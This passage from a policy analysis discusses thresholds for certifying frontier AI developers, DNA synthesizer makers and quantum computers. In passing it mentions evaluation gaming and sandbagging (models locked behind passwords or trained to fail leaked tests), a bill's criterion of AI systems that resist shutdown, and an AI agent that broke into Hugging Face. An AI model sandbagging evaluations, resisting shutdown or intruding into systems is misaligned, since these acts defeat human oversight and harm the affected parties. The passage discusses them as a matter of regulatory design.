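Both money tests include *affiliates*, so that a rich parent cannot avoid them by putting its AI work in a poor subsidiary. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting error. It covers a company that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns the developer directly, which is the most common arrangement. A court might well read the clause to include direct owners, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove the doubt.

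### How a compute line ages

A compute threshold goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. They clean the training data, change the model's design and waste less computation. A threshold of 10^26 operations may cover every worrying model this year but miss some next year.

The speed of this change is uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This means that efficiency grew almost threefold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Their data ended in 2023 and measured how well models predict text, so the rate could be quite different for skills such as hacking or laboratory planning. The rate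 also depends on whether one counts the help developers get from other companies' models.

If the computation required falls by a factor of *g* each year, a tenfold fall takes 1 ÷ log10(*g*) years. When *g* is 3, this is 1 ÷ 0.477, or 2.1 years. The table also includes faster rates to show how sensitive a law is to this assumption. The third column shows how soon B's 5 × 10^25 operations would be enough to match a model that takes 10^26 today.

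| Gain per year | Years until the same ability needs ten times less computation | Months until B can match today's 10^26 model | Total gain in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 8 | 9 times |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 5 | 36 times |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 3 | 256 times |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 2 | 3,600 times |

Epoch's own range would put the tenfold fall 1.4 to 3.9 years away. The 60-fold rate seems very unlikely to last two years. But even the slowest rate in the table is a problem for a fixed threshold, because B would match today's covered models within eight months and still have no obligations under any of the American texts.

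A cost threshold also weakens when chips get cheaper or training methods improve. The AI Kill Switch Act measures cost using US cloud computing prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). With the chips in the earlier example, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $139 million, which is above the bill's $100 million threshold. If the price halves, the same training run costs about $69 million and falls below it.

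### Computation that the count can miss

*Distillation* means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the computation. If B distilled C's model, B's total would still be 5 × 10^25, because the FRONTIER Act's definition does not count the computation used to train C's model towards B's total. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. That rule is sensible, but the authority would need a way to find out whose outputs a developer had used.

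Later stages of training are easier to include. Developers usually start by training a model to predict text, then improve it with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The FRONTIER Act counts both stages, along with fine-tuning and other substantial changes. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first stage and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. This can happen months after the model went on sale, so developers near the threshold need to keep a running total. The law should specify whether to count the operations the model uses to produce its practice attempts, since these can be a large part of the total.

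A training threshold does not count the computation used to run a model after it has been trained. Anyone with enough chips can make a model far more capable without retraining it, by letting it work on a problem for longer or by running it many times and keeping the best result. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 1 percent of attempts, and a computer program can recognise a success. In 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. ControlAI's separate licence for data centres comes closer to covering this use, because it applies to the hardware whatever the owner uses it for.

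### Testing what the model can do

A law could cover any developer whose model has dangerous abilities. It would then apply even if distillation or better training methods had reduced the computation the model needed, and it would leave out a huge model that is useless for causing harm. It could also cover dangerous specialised models. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks, so a dangerous model trained purely on biological data could fall outside it, however much computation the training used.

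The FRONTIER Act's tiers depend entirely on computation and money, although Saxena described it as setting duties "according to what a system can do". Abilities matter only when a covered developer assesses its own models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, does define the systems it covers by ability. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include that a system can speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and continue to operate when a person tries to shut it down.

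Criteria like these are difficult to draft because a law must specify how much of each ability counts, under what test, and whether a system must meet one criterion or all of them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That agent appears to meet the criterion on secured systems, but few people would call it a superintelligence. Even ordinary programming tools speed up AI research to some extent.

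Timing is a more basic difficulty for certification. Nobody can test a model before it is built, so a company would learn that it needed a certificate only after building the model the certificate was meant to control, when a thief could already have copied it.

Developers can also influence the result. They can lock a model's abilities behind a password that the examiner does not have. More simply, they could run the test without the software tools that customers will use, make only a few attempts at each task, or train the model to fail a test whose questions have leaked. Honest developers may also underestimate a model's abilities, because users often find better ways to prompt it after its release. If every developer had to test its models to prove that it was exempt, the smallest companies would have to pay for evaluations that they could avoid under a compute threshold.

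Capability tests work better as a correction to a compute threshold than as a replacement for it. The EU AI Act works roughly this way. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing a systemic risk by default, but its developer can present evidence that it does not, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. Developers then have to come forward before training if their planned computation exceeds the threshold, and test results can bring in others or let some out later. If B's distilled model proved excellent at breaking into computer networks, the Commission could designate it even if B had used only 5 × 10^24 operations, provided it knew the model existed. A simple registration duty well below the main threshold would help the Commission learn of such models and require little work from developers.

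### Modified and open-weight models

Many companies adapt a model that someone else has trained, and lawmakers have to decide when this makes them developers in their own right. Suppose A publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a hospital fine-tunes a copy on its own records with 10^21 operations, adding one part in 200,000 to the computation used in training. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training together with later changes, so the hospital's version is a frontier model trained with slightly more than 2 × 10^26 operations. Whether the hospital becomes a frontier developer depends on what it means to have "trained" such a model. It could mean that the hospital must have used that much computation itself, or that the last company to do any training is responsible for the whole model.

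A separate threshold for modifications solves this. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set one at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For A's model, that would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, far more than the hospital would use. A proportional threshold rises as models grow, but it can exempt dangerous modifications. Using reinforcement learning to teach a single dangerous skill, or removing a model's safeguards, might take far less than a third of the original computation. A modification that deliberately adds or restores a dangerous ability should count however little computation it uses.

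The company that publishes an open-weight model remains its developer under most of these texts. The FRONTIER Act treats making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, and lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a fresh risk assessment. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill explicitly includes open-source release. The AI Kill Switch Act is the exception, because a developer that gives its model away may not earn the required $500 million from it. That bill also covers only systems offered to other people. Broadband Breakfast noted that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Ted Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill, involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill therefore might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

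### Who may move the line

Since any compute line will age, a law has to say who can change it. The current texts give very different answers.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years. The official would have to aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, taking better algorithms and hardware into account, but could only *raise* the thresholds. A higher threshold would exempt the growing number of ordinary companies that cross 10^26 operations as chips get cheaper. It would not address dangerous abilities becoming available below the threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 by the first two-year review. The official could publish a report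 showing that the threshold was nine times too high, but would have no power to lower it.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a broader or narrower definition, but the change takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution, which normally requires passage by both chambers and the president's signature. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The European Commission can change the EU's figure itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

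There are good reasons to keep the decision with elected legislators. An agency that can lower the threshold can extend its own power to companies that never expected regulation, and a start-up that planned its training run around the old threshold could need a certificate halfway through. Industry would also fight a bill that gave an agency unlimited discretion. But Congress has not passed a law on frontier models in the more than three years since Altman asked for one, so it is unlikely to revise a technical number every year or two.

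A workable compromise would let the agency raise or lower the compute threshold within limits set by Congress, for example between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. Only Congress could lower it below 10^25, because the law would then start to cover many more companies than the few it was meant for. The agency would have to publish its evidence for any change, and the change would apply only to training that begins at least 180 days later, a delay the FRONTIER Act already requires before new thresholds take effect. The revenue and spending thresholds could rise with inflation.

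## Deciding which DNA synthesizers and makers are covered

Most AI developers run the models they train, so a regulator can hold one company responsible for both training and running them. Synthetic DNA often involves more organizations, since one company builds the synthesizer, another may run it and sell the DNA, and a laboratory uses the DNA. Regulators have to decide which of them needs a certificate.

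A synthesizer joins *nucleotides*, the chemical units whose order makes up a genetic sequence. Scientists measure a strand's length by counting its nucleotides. American rules group DNA and its close relative RNA as *nucleic acids*.

### Maker, provider or laboratory

A company that makes DNA to order, which the rules call a *provider*, is the easiest to supervise. It makes the DNA on its own machines from sequences that customers send, so it sees every sequence and knows who ordered it before shipping anything.

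The maker of a benchtop synthesizer may deal with its customer only once. Suppose a maker sells a machine to a university in 2027, after confirming that the biology department does real research. By 2031 the professor who ordered the machine has left, 30 people have used the machine, and the department has sold it to a start-up. The maker has done everything a duty to check buyers requires, but nobody has checked the users or what they made.

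A laboratory knows who uses its DNA synthesizer and controls the room where it is kept. But there are far more laboratories than makers, and a laboratory should not be the only one to check its own work.

Some organisations also have several roles. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Compliance Table for Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* has a separate note for shared university facilities, contract research companies and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. Under the note, their treatment depends on whether they "synthesize and distribute" nucleic acids. A shared facility might therefore count as a provider when it makes DNA for a visiting company, and as a user when it makes DNA for its own experiments. A law can deal with this by attaching duties to each activity and letting one organisation hold more than one approval.

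### How screening became a condition of research funding

In 2006, journalists from *The Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA to a residential address. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the Washington think tank IFP, suggests that the resulting controversy may have pushed governments and companies towards screening. In 2009, leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol, which they updated in 2017. The protocol covers checks on sequences and customers, record-keeping, and when to alert the authorities, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

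Membership is voluntary. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that sells synthetic DNA, wants the government to regulate it. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the sale.

The US government's first guidance, in 2010, was voluntary too. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised it in 2023. HHS gave several reasons in its Federal Register notice (2023), including that benchtop machines were increasingly common in laboratories and that sequences outside the official lists of dangerous organisms could also cause harm.

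The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), backed the guidance with a condition on federal funding. Researchers who received this funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the Framework. ASPR's *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* confirms that the condition also covered benchtop machines. A supplier had to declare its compliance, screen orders, check customers, report suspicious purchases, keep records and protect its computer systems.

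The weakness was that suppliers attested to their own compliance with the Framework. They could use a federal form, published on omb.report, or their own wording. For example, in *Does Biosynthesis adhere to the guidelines*, Bio-Synthesis "self-attests" to compliance. The statement may well be true, but no outside examiner had to confirm it.

President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the Framework in January 2025. On 5 May 2025 he gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the Framework. In June 2026 Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the office that more than 400 days had passed and that it was still unclear whether a new version existed.

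The delay caused a problem because the old Framework was due to change in October 2026. Suppliers would have to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even ones that do not resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before the change, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

### The policy of November 2026

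The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It is the closest thing in American practice to certifying the makers of DNA synthesizers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes how it divides the work:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the standards and verifies *screeners*, the services that check sequences.
- HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, publishes a list of *Adherent Suppliers*. These can be providers, machine makers or resellers, and they can meet the requirements alone or together.
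- Organisations with federal life-sciences funding may buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop machines only from suppliers on the list.

A small machine maker could therefore hire a verified screener instead of building its own screening system. Their contract would need to specify who investigates a flagged job, because otherwise each could assume the other was doing it.

The biggest change for benchtop machines is that certification no longer concerns only their sale. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that a machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. It may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified. In the university example, the machine would still check sequences in 2031, whoever was using it, but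 would not necessarily detect whether that person was allowed in the laboratory.

The policy comes into full force in October 2027. Institutions that violate it can lose their federal research funding for up to five years. NIST will also try to get dangerous requests past screeners and suppliers, which is much better evidence of whether screening works than a form.

But the policy covers only people who take federal research money. A maker that sells to both universities with federal grants and private companies has to be on the list to supply the universities. It might screen the private companies' jobs as well, but according to NTI nothing requires it to. A competitor that sells only to private buyers can ignore the policy. A place on the list is therefore a certificate that works like a licence only for sales to federally funded laboratories.

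*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, gives further objections from American biosecurity experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules on machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages makers to buy back or exchange older machines but does not require it. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. If NIST falls behind, there may be too few verified screeners when the buying rule takes effect.

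### What Congress could add

An executive policy can attach conditions to government money, but only a statute can bind the whole market. The most prominent bill is the U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* summarises the main duties as screening orders, verifying customers and passing a *conformity assessment* (a check of whether a supplier meets the standard), with audits. Fines could reach $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for an organisation.

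Beyond its synthesis provisions, the bill would give the White House 90 days to assess federal oversight of biological risks (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*). It would also set up a "governance sandbox" where NIST could test screening tools before making rules about them, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

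AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* lists two other bills. The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act would have NIST develop technical standards, and the Securing Gene Synthesis Act would make screening mandatory. NTI wants Congress to merge S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and cover every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, regardless of who their customers are. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, and NTI is aiming for early in the next Congress.

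Mandatory screening of synthesis orders has unusually broad support. On 3 June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for a law requiring all manufacturers to screen orders and keep records, according to GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* names Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman among the signatories. Suleyman's book had called for certified producers of synthesizers as well as screening. The letter's demand is narrower, and Congress could meet it without creating a licensing agency.

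### Rules outside the United States

Britain's voluntary screening guidance, published in October 2024, addresses makers of benchtop synthesizers as well as companies that sell DNA. The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would legally require sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines to carry out checks. An international standard, ISO 20688-2, covers the production and quality control of synthetic genes and includes biosecurity checks. A company can adopt it voluntarily, and a government could make it compulsory by writing it into a law or contract.

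| Rule | Is it compulsory? | Does it cover benchtop machines? |
|---|---|---|
| US Framework of 2024 | Was a condition of federal funding; now replaced | Yes, mainly when a laboratory bought one |
| US policy of November 2026 | For federally funded buyers, in stages until October 2027 | Yes, including jobs run after the sale |
| S. 3741 | Would be, if enacted | NTI wants the final law to cover all makers |
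| UK guidance | No | Yes |
| EU Biotech Act proposal | Would be, if adopted | Yes |
| ISO 20688-2 | No, unless a law or contract requires it | Written for producers of DNA |
| Industry consortium's protocol | No, but members agree to follow it | Written mainly for companies that fill orders |

Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories. That seems plausible for suppliers with many American customers, but less so for those that sell mainly in their own country. About 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

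### The duties of a certified maker

The maker has to confirm who is buying the machine and whether they have a legitimate use for it. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024) also lists a duty to report potentially illegitimate orders for machines. A new company working from a rented room is harder to assess than a university, but many honest biotechnology companies start that way. The law should let such a company show that it is legitimate through evidence such as a lease, the names of its scientists and a site visit.

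For each job, the synthesizer sends the sequence to a screener, which compares it with known sequences of concern and either authorises the job or holds it for a person to review. Suppose a maker has 500 machines in use, each running 200 jobs a year. If the screener flags 1 percent of the 100,000 jobs and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 500 hours a year, or about a quarter of one employee's time. If it flags 5 percent, the maker needs more than one full-time reviewer. False alarms therefore add a lot of work for a small maker and delay scientists who have done nothing wrong.

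The 2026 policy requires suppliers to keep records for at least eight years. A synthesizer's log stored only on the machine would be of little use if the laboratory were under suspicion, so the screener or maker should hold a copy. Because these logs can reveal a company's unpublished research, the law should specify who may read them and for what purpose. Otherwise, private laboratories will have good reason to avoid machines that connect to the internet.

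The maker of a DNA synthesizer can require owners to report a sale and can withhold authorisation until it has checked the new owner. This works only while the maker exists and the machine depends on its service, so the certificate should require a plan for bankruptcy, such as another company taking over the checks. Tracing machines transferred without notice is a matter for enforcement.

Screening software needs updates as scientists learn more about which sequences are dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past screening software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies issued fixes before the study appeared. A machine that had been offline for a year would have missed them. A sensible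 rule would end a machine's permission to work offline after a fixed period, say 30 days, unless it had installed the latest update.

Better offline screening might reduce the need for a constant connection. Radical Numerics, a company mentioned in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without the internet. NIST would need to test that claim before a regulator relied on it.

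### What is known about machines and compliance

In an earlier NTI report, *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (2023), Sarah Carter, Jaime Yassif and Christopher Isaac warned that the machines were improving quickly. They expected newer methods to allow strands several thousand nucleotides long within two to five years, and they urged makers to screen both buyers and sequences. About half of that period has now passed. The case for acting holds even if the forecast is somewhat off, because makers can build screening into new machines far more easily than they can add it to thousands already in laboratories.

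Evidence on compliance is more limited. The Johns Hopkins centre published a *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. Buyers could use it to see which companies claimed to follow the 2024 rules, but not how well each company's screening worked.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), of the funder Sentinel Bio, say that by 2030 they want more than 80 percent of companies that supply synthetic DNA or benchtop DNA synthesizers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If 80 percent of companies screened and 90 percent of those passed the tests, 72 percent of all companies would have effective screening. Because a determined buyer needs only one supplier, the other 28 percent would still be a serious gap.

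The same goals include making it hard for a bad actor to identify which companies might let an order through. A public list of approved suppliers partly conflicts with this, because anyone can see who is missing from it. This is hard to avoid while approval is optional, since honest buyers need the list. If every supplier needed approval to trade, people could no longer use the list to find lawful businesses that don't screen orders.

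### Four scope tests on two machines

A compulsory scheme needs a definition of the machines it covers. It could depend on the longest strand a machine can make, the amount of DNA it produces, how fast it works, or whether it has its own screening. Suppose two makers want to sell new machines:

- Machine X makes 96 strands at a time, each up to 100 nucleotides long. It can do two runs a day and produces 20 micrograms of DNA in each. It sends every job to a verified screener.
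- Machine Y makes two strands at a time, each up to 3,000 nucleotides long. It does one run a day and produces 2 micrograms. It has no screening.

At full capacity, X makes 96 × 100 × 2 = 19,200 nucleotides of sequence a day and Y makes 2 × 3,000 = 6,000.

| Possible test for coverage | Machine X | Machine Y |
|---|---|---|
| Can make strands of 200 nucleotides or more | No | Yes |
| Can make strands of 50 nucleotides or more | Yes | Yes |
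| Produces more than 10 micrograms in a run | Yes | No |
| Makes more than 10,000 nucleotides a day | Yes | No |
| Has no verified screening | No | Yes |

The tests for quantity and speed cover X, but Y deserves more attention because it makes long strands. X is fast because it makes many short strands, which laboratories use in large numbers for routine work such as diagnostic tests. A law that required a machine to pass both the 200-nucleotide test and the speed test would cover neither X, whose strands are too short, nor Y, which is too slow. Similarly, a law that requires both high spending and high revenue can leave out an AI developer with high spending and low revenue.

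Length is a better test, but it doesn't show what a sequence does, so it can capture long strands that are harmless and miss short ones that matter. The 2024 Framework began with a screening threshold of 200 nucleotides and planned to lower it to 50 in October 2026. The new policy also uses 50. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but thought even this limit left a weakness. Lowering the limit catches more sequences, but it also brings in more routine work and accidental matches.

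A maker should have to build screening into its DNA synthesizers to be certified, and doing so should not exempt it from the scheme. If it did, nobody would have to check that the screening software still worked after the machines were sold. Certification should instead be cheap and quick for such a maker, because its machines already do what the rules require.

The simplest definition would cover any machine that can make strands at least as long as the screening threshold, with no exemption for slow machines or small makers. The regulator should judge the length from what the hardware can do, because an update could remove a limit set in software and turn an exempt machine into a covered one. Makers of machines below the threshold could simply register, so that the regulator would know what was on the market if the threshold fell again.

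### The Federal Select Agent Program

The United States already has a working model for laboratories. The Federal Select Agent Program controls the possession, use and transfer of roughly 60 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it together. Congress greatly strengthened the controls in 2002, after the anthrax letters of 2001.

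An organisation must register before it can hold a listed agent. To register, it names a responsible official and tells the programme which agents it will keep, in which rooms, and who will have access. The FBI checks each person, and the law excludes several groups, including fugitives and people with serious criminal convictions. Approval lasts up to three years. For the most dangerous agents, employers must also judge whether staff are reliable and keep watching for warning signs. Inspectors visit before the programme approves a registration and can return without notice. The programme must approve each transfer to another laboratory in advance.

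Despite its name, this registration is in effect a licence, because holding an agent without approval is a crime.

Approval and inspection do not catch everything. In 2015 the Defense Department disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had sent anthrax samples to dozens of laboratories over about a decade, believing the bacteria were dead when some were still alive. Dugway was registered and subject to inspection, but its method for killing the bacteria was unreliable. An inspector of DNA synthesizers should therefore test whether a machine refuses to make a forbidden sequence, as well as read the laboratory's procedures.

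Copying the whole programme would be excessive. If 5,000 laboratories each had 20 people using a synthesizer, the FBI would have to check 100,000 people, most of whom only want short strands for routine experiments. Registering the laboratory and a responsible person would be enough for ordinary use. Background checks and advance inspections could apply only to laboratories that want permission to make sequences of concern, for example to develop a vaccine.

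Congress might be able to build on existing law. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that Congress provide clearer authority to regulate DNA synthesis, including benchtop machines, under the statutes behind the Select Agent Program or a similar law.

Of the programme's features, its list transfers least well. A list tells laboratories exactly what the law covers, but it can be slow to change. The programme did not add the SARS virus until 2012, nine years after the outbreak. A list of names also works better for organisms than for pieces of DNA. A dangerous bacterium shares many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so screening by name alone will block legitimate work, and a newly designed sequence may have no name to look up.

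Screening by function should deal with these problems better, but it requires scientists to predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do, and they often cannot. The 2026 policy assigns NIST to maintain both a list and an algorithm for identifying sequences of concern. Both will need frequent revision, so neither should determine who needs a certificate. If the law defines coverage by the machine and the activity, NIST can add a sequence without changing which companies and laboratories the scheme covers.

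## Deciding which quantum computers are covered

The main danger of a quantum computer is that it could break *public-key encryption*, which lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret. In RSA, a widely used version, the recipient multiplies two prime numbers, publishes the very large result and keeps the primes secret. Anyone can use the published number to lock a message, but opening it requires the primes. For a common key length of 2,048 bits (RSA-2048), *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that the best attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2^112 operations, which would take a supercomputer doing 10^18 operations a second around 160 million years.

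In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a large enough quantum computer do this in hours or days. The method also breaks *elliptic-curve* cryptography, which uses shorter keys. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists things that elliptic curves protect, including web traffic, private messages, electronic passports and the digital signatures that prove a software update is genuine. An attacker who could forge those signatures might send malicious software to a hospital's equipment as an official update.

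### Physical and error-corrected qubits

A quantum computer must be large and accurate to run Shor's method. A *physical qubit* is one hardware unit, such as a trapped atom or a tiny superconducting circuit, and is error-prone. If one operation in 1,000 goes wrong, the chance of completing 1,000 operations without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. For 10,000 operations, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. Breaking an elliptic-curve key takes tens of millions of operations.

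Engineers therefore spread the information in one error-corrected qubit, or *logical qubit*, over many physical qubits, so that the machine can find and repair mistakes as it works. The number required depends on the design. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits, or about 3,200 for each logical qubit. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to fewer than a million, with 1,399 logical qubits and about 700 physical qubits for each.

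A machine with a million physical qubits would therefore provide about 300 logical qubits under the 2019 design and about 1,400 under the 2025 design. If its error rate were too high, it would provide none, because extra qubits would add errors faster than the machine could correct them. A law that counted only physical qubits would treat all three cases the same.

### The American export rule

Entry 4A906 on the US export control list is the closest thing to a legal definition of a worrying quantum computer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added it on 6 September 2024 in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). The entry defines which computers are covered using both the number of physical qubits and the average error of a controlled-NOT, a basic operation on two neighbouring qubits.

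| Physical qubits | Export licence required if the average two-qubit error is |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% or less |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% or less |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% or less |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% or less |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% or less |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% or less |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% or less |
| 2,000 or more | Any level |

A qubit counts only if it works to the machine's specifications, the operator can fully control it, and the machine can perform operations between it and any other working qubit. The error limit rises with size because larger machines can tolerate more errors and still correct them. The Bureau of Industry and Security thought this tolerance levelled off at an error of about 1 percent for machines with around 2,000 qubits. But the last row has no error limit, so it also covers large machines that are too inaccurate to be useful.

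The entry excludes *annealing* machines, which search for good solutions to a problem by letting a quantum system settle into a low-energy state, so an annealer with 5,000 qubits needs no licence under 4A906. The entry covers specially designed qubit chips and control equipment, and the same rule added separate entries for some of the cooling systems and materials that quantum computer makers use.

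Later amendments don't seem to have changed the thresholds. A correction to the rule on the government website govinfo lists errors in two other entries but none in this one, and Base's *ECCN 4A906*, an undated online copy of the entry, has the same figures.

Exporters need a licence for every destination unless an exception applies. One exception covers countries with equivalent controls, which in 2024 included Italy, the United Kingdom, Australia and France (Kristen Smith, 2024, *Commerce Department Implements Export Controls on Critical Tech to Protect National Security*). When a licence is needed, officials normally approve exports to a group made up mostly of allies, refuse them to a group that includes China, and decide the rest case by case.

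The allies acted separately because the international body that normally agrees on export controls had not adopted any for these quantum computers. Spain issued its rules in May 2023, France in February 2024 and Denmark in June 2024. Canada and the Netherlands also have controls, and the European Union added quantum computers to its common export control list in 2025.

### Four machines compared

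Suppose four companies want to sell quantum computers abroad. The figures are hypothetical.

| Machine | Qubits | Average error | Limit at that size | Licence needed? | A change that would reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 98 | 0.08% | 0.01% | No | Two more qubits |
| Q | 150 | 0.11% | 0.1% | No | Error falls to 0.1% |
| R | 1,200 | 0.5% | 0.6% | Yes | Error rises above 0.6% |
| S | 2,100 | 3% | None | Yes | 101 qubits stop working |

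Machine P is the most accurate, but at its current size it would need a licence only if its maker cut the error rate to an eighth of its present level. Adding two qubits would also make a licence necessary, because the error limit is ten times looser at 100 qubits. Machine Q would need a licence if its accuracy rose from 99.89 to 99.9 percent, which engineers might achieve by recalibrating it, without changing any hardware.

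Machine S needs a licence although it gets about one operation in 33 wrong, which makes it much less useful than P.

A certification law that copied this table would need to specify how to measure error rates. They can vary from day to day and between pairs of qubits, so a maker close to a limit could choose a bad day for the test. An inspector should use the best average the machine has sustained over, say, a week. The law should also smooth out the table's steps, for example with a formula that gradually lowers the permitted error as machines get smaller.

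### A licence to export is not a licence to build

The export rule does not restrict building a quantum computer in the United States. An American company could build and run a machine with a million nearly perfect qubits there without applying for a licence under 4A906.

The rule does affect whom companies employ, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, even inside the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided not to require individual licences for quantum staff. More than half of American degrees in the field go to temporary residents, and the bureau expected restrictions on employees from the countries of greatest concern to be "devastating" to progress. Employers must instead report each year on the employees from those countries who receive the technology, and within 30 days when one leaves. This requirement was still in force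 in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports*.

The government already learns from these reports about some of the companies building advanced machines. Requiring every such company to register would be a modest extension, but requiring them to get permission before building would be a much larger one. The Bureau chose its thresholds to identify technical sophistication, and a 34-qubit machine is far from able to break RSA-2048.

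A rule can also be too broad. CustomsMobile's *Quantum computer* (2024) reproduces a US Treasury definition covering any computer that performs computations using the collective properties of quantum states, whatever its size or accuracy. A certification law with this definition would cover a two-qubit device in a university teaching laboratory.

### How the danger line moves

A hardware threshold for quantum computers, like a compute threshold for AI, becomes outdated as methods improve. Better methods have repeatedly reduced the number of qubits needed to break a code, even without better hardware.

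| Estimate | Code broken | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå (2019) | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% error |
| *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (2025) | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | About 5 days | Noisy qubits |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | 0.1% error and a more compact form of error correction |
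| Babbush and colleagues (2026) | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes | 0.1% error |
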